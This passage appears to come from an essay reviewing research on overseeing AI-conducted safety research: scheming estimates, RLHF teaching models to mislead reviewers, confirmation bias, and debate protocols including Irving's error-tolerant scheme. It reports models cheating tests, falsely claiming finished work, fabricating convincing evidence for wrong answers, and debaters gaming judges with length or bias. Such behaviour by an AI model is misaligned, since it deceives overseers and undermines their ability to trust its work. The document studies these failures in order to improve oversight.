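They begin by saying that the research has to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely measure this by releasing the model and watching what it does, so they use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results reveal. Even if agents could do most of this work as crisp tasks, such as improving a score that people have agreed on, someone would still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing. That decision went wrong when a hospital algorithm predicted costs instead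 of need.

The estimate also has to combine many findings whose errors may be related. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start out even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as one paper, and the odds are only 2 to 1. Forecasters and safety engineers already have methods for mapping such connections, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but these methods can include only the connections that someone has noticed.

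The next premise is that people are consistently bad at judging such questions. The historical evidence for this is that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little reason to. But physicists eventually gave up the aether because of experiments and a better theory, so the same history can be used against the premise. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing has corrected many scientific mistakes, but they reply that safety research can't rely on it, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

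This reply is open to challenge. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first failures may be small enough to learn from, and Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. But they doubt that lessons from weaker models will carry over to models that surpass people, and experiments on the weaker models can't settle whether they will. The reply also assumes that one mistake could be catastrophic, and they acknowledge that the size of this risk is contested.

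They then argue that reviewers will find mistakes in AI-generated research harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Agents make errors that people wouldn't think to look for, share training data and therefore errors, produce more work than anyone can read closely, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow. Some of these traits can also help reviewers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knows about this kind of mistake can search for it automatically. Developers can also rerun an agent's experiments, or have other agents try to refute its conclusions, more cheaply than they could with human researchers.

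The paper cites figures from the developers' own tests of 2026 models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Training has therefore not made the models reliably honest about failure. But the developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed in ordinary research.

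The last premise is that no existing training method reliably solves the problem. A developer could train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope the skill carries over. Optimists point out that models already write well, although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that readers recognise good writing when they see it, so their feedback on it is reliable. A developer could also divide a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this helps whenever people can judge the parts better than the whole, but leave open how often that is true of safety research. The premise therefore describes gaps in current methods and doesn't show that the methods must fail. Overall, they identify a way the plan could go wrong but don't estimate how likely it is.

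### What training for approval does to mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues give another reason to expect hidden mistakes, and it has the most direct experimental support. Agents trained on human feedback learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Reviewers' average approval of a piece of work $x$ is again the truth $Y(x)$ (1 if the work is correct, 0 if not) plus their average error $b(x)$. A model that imitates expert labels copies $b$ on the cases it is given. But a model that is rewarded for approval chooses $x$ itself, so it can raise its reward either by producing correct work or by finding work for which $b$ is large, and a wrong answer that every reviewer accepts gets the same reward as a correct answer that they all accept.

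Selection alone can concentrate the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports. Of these, 700 are sound, 200 contain a mistake that reviewers notice nine times out of ten, and 100 contain a mistake that they never notice. Reviewers approve all the sound reports, 20 of those with a noticeable mistake and all 100 with a hidden one. Review cuts the share of wrong reports from 30% to about 15% of the 820 approved. But hidden mistakes, which were a third of all mistakes, are now five sixths of them. A second review by similar people would catch only 18 of the remaining 120.

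So far the number of hidden mistakes hasn't grown, but it can if hiding mistakes is easier for an agent to learn than avoiding them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a stand-in for people's ratings.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the first with one of two reward models, fitted either to people's ratings of similar arguments or to their general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers saw that people reviewing programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the second model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward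 correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training. The table covers tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

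| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' true accuracy hardly improved. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless. The trained question-answering model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Some of the later programs passed every test a reviewer wrote but failed most of the full test set, and they were also harder to read.

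When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a probe on the model's activations, which did little better than chance at detecting programs that had become misleading through ordinary training, although a similar probe had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly.

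The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers had tight time limits. Reviewers with a day for each program would have caught more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, but they get feedback on a few papers a year, whereas training adjusts a model directly and repeatedly towards whatever earns approval.

### Giving reviewers more time and help

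If haste were the main problem, longer research should help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with people who knew that an AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They did so partly in response to an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Their re-analysis of that study suggests that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question they can.

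In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a chatbot that had answered exactly three of the four questions correctly when asked directly. They would have scored 75% by accepting those direct answers. They showed some discernment, moving about half as far towards the chatbot's answer (in log-odds) when it was wrong as when it was right.

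Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. Final scores were 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant difference. However, on questions where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

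In the second experiment, people had much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each. For every question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
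| The same, with suggested questions | 73% |
| Online research without AI help (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every one of GPT-4's answers. Their confidence in those answers rose during the research even when the answers were wrong, and a bonus of \$15 per correct answer in the later part of the experiment did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Two of the ten people who never saw an AI answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who did.

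The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The web may contain misleading evidence on the same questions that misled GPT-4, so people who had seen no AI answer could have become just as confident in the same mistakes. Ten people are too few to rule this out. The suggested questions were also weak, as experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. The results are therefore evidence against these simple kinds of help, but more elaborate kinds might still work.

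### Two models arguing before a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, develops the idea of showing a reviewer both sides. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question and respond to each other, and a human or a weaker model picks a winner. In training, the winner earns the reward. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because an honest debater can lead the judge to the weakest point of a false argument, and the judge then has to assess only that point.

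When experts share a blind spot, debate has an advantage over collecting labels because it can change the judge's mind. A model arguing that an artery is blocked could point to a subtle sign in the ECG and explain why it matters. But if the judge dismisses the sign, the honest model loses, and training teaches both models to argue as the profession does.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges began with beliefs about the topic, and about half began with a false one. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The full set of experiments, including group discussions, involved 507 people without expertise in the topics.

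Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, people read a conversation with a single model that defended either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but judges started below chance and finished less than eight points above it. A vote among several judges after the debate was 62.5% accurate, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

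Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. With no beliefs assigned in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, reading the debates reinforced the error, and its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

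In the study by Carro and colleagues, the human judges held false beliefs that specialists could correct, and the honest debater could draw on those specialists' writing. The study did not test mistakes shared by a whole profession, where expert judges would be harder to persuade and the debater would have fewer authorities to cite.

Presentation can also outweigh the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that influenced at least one AI judge,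 so ordinary speeches would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would push it to find rewrites like these. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes earlier experiments in which dishonest human debaters won by using ambiguous language or long arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

In their maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic to training and rewarded it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training with an answer checker. In early trials, however, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limiting critics to 150 words or fewer solved this but also shortened useful criticism. The researchers could identify the problem because they had the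 correct answers, which a developer would not have for a fuzzy task.

Having models compete may not be the best arrangement. In tests with weak AI judges, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that having two models work through their disagreements together beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier four-game comparison in which debate did best, although every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

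### A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate safe even when the judge makes systematic mistakes. The method assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but doesn't require anyone to know which ones.

One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The argument divides the claim into smaller questions, some of which go to a human judge. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks questions whose answers he may overwrite. If $R(x)=1$, he can replace the judge's answer to question $x$ with any answer he likes. The rule must satisfy

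$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution of questions. In other words, Bob may overwrite at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions drawn from $\mu$.

If Alice's case for a false claim depends on the judge's mistaken answers, Bob can correct them, because he is allowed to change enough answers to cover all the mistakes. But he can also replace correct answers with false ones, so a true claim wins only if Alice has an argument that still holds whichever fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong. The method therefore protects against false claims but rejects some true ones. Irving's result also assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and he is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

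A list of every question Bob wants to overwrite would be too long to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on questions sampled from $\mu$ would show whether it stays within the limit. The copy would have to anticipate a great deal, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

The choice of $\mu$ matters because debaters decide what to ask the judge. In the example of ten thousand patients, the experts' majority is wrong about 200 people, or 2%, all of whom have the unusual pattern. Suppose half of the questions in a debate concern people with that pattern. The majority is wrong about two thirds of those people, so it gets a third of the debate's questions wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% of the questions asked in the debate, Bob can correct only a small part of the mistakes, and Alice may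 win with a false claim.

If $\varepsilon$ is instead 2% of all patients, Bob's allowance covers all 200 mistakes. But he could also use it to overwrite the answers for any 200 of the 300 people with the pattern, so Alice would struggle to establish anything true about them. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to make debate safe or useful. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of questions people normally face.

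*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a single model and checks its answers. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone who applies the guarantees has to supply both rates for their own setting, which raises the same difficulty as supplying $\varepsilon$.

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare with the judge's answers. Dai also suspected that few claims would survive Bob's power to overwrite, because the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions.

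Irving gave two answers to the question about measurement. For some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can answer more accurately than the judge, and comparing their answers with the judge's gives some idea of $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, a developer could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on the task it is needed for, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expected developers to need it.

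The larger team would supply a trusted sample, which helps only if the team doesn't share the judge's blind spot. The developer can get more protection by raising $\varepsilon$ as far as the task allows, but the judge's true error rate could still be higher than $\varepsilon$. In another comment, Irving names automated safety research as a particular concern, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A larger team of safety researchers could easily share that optimism.
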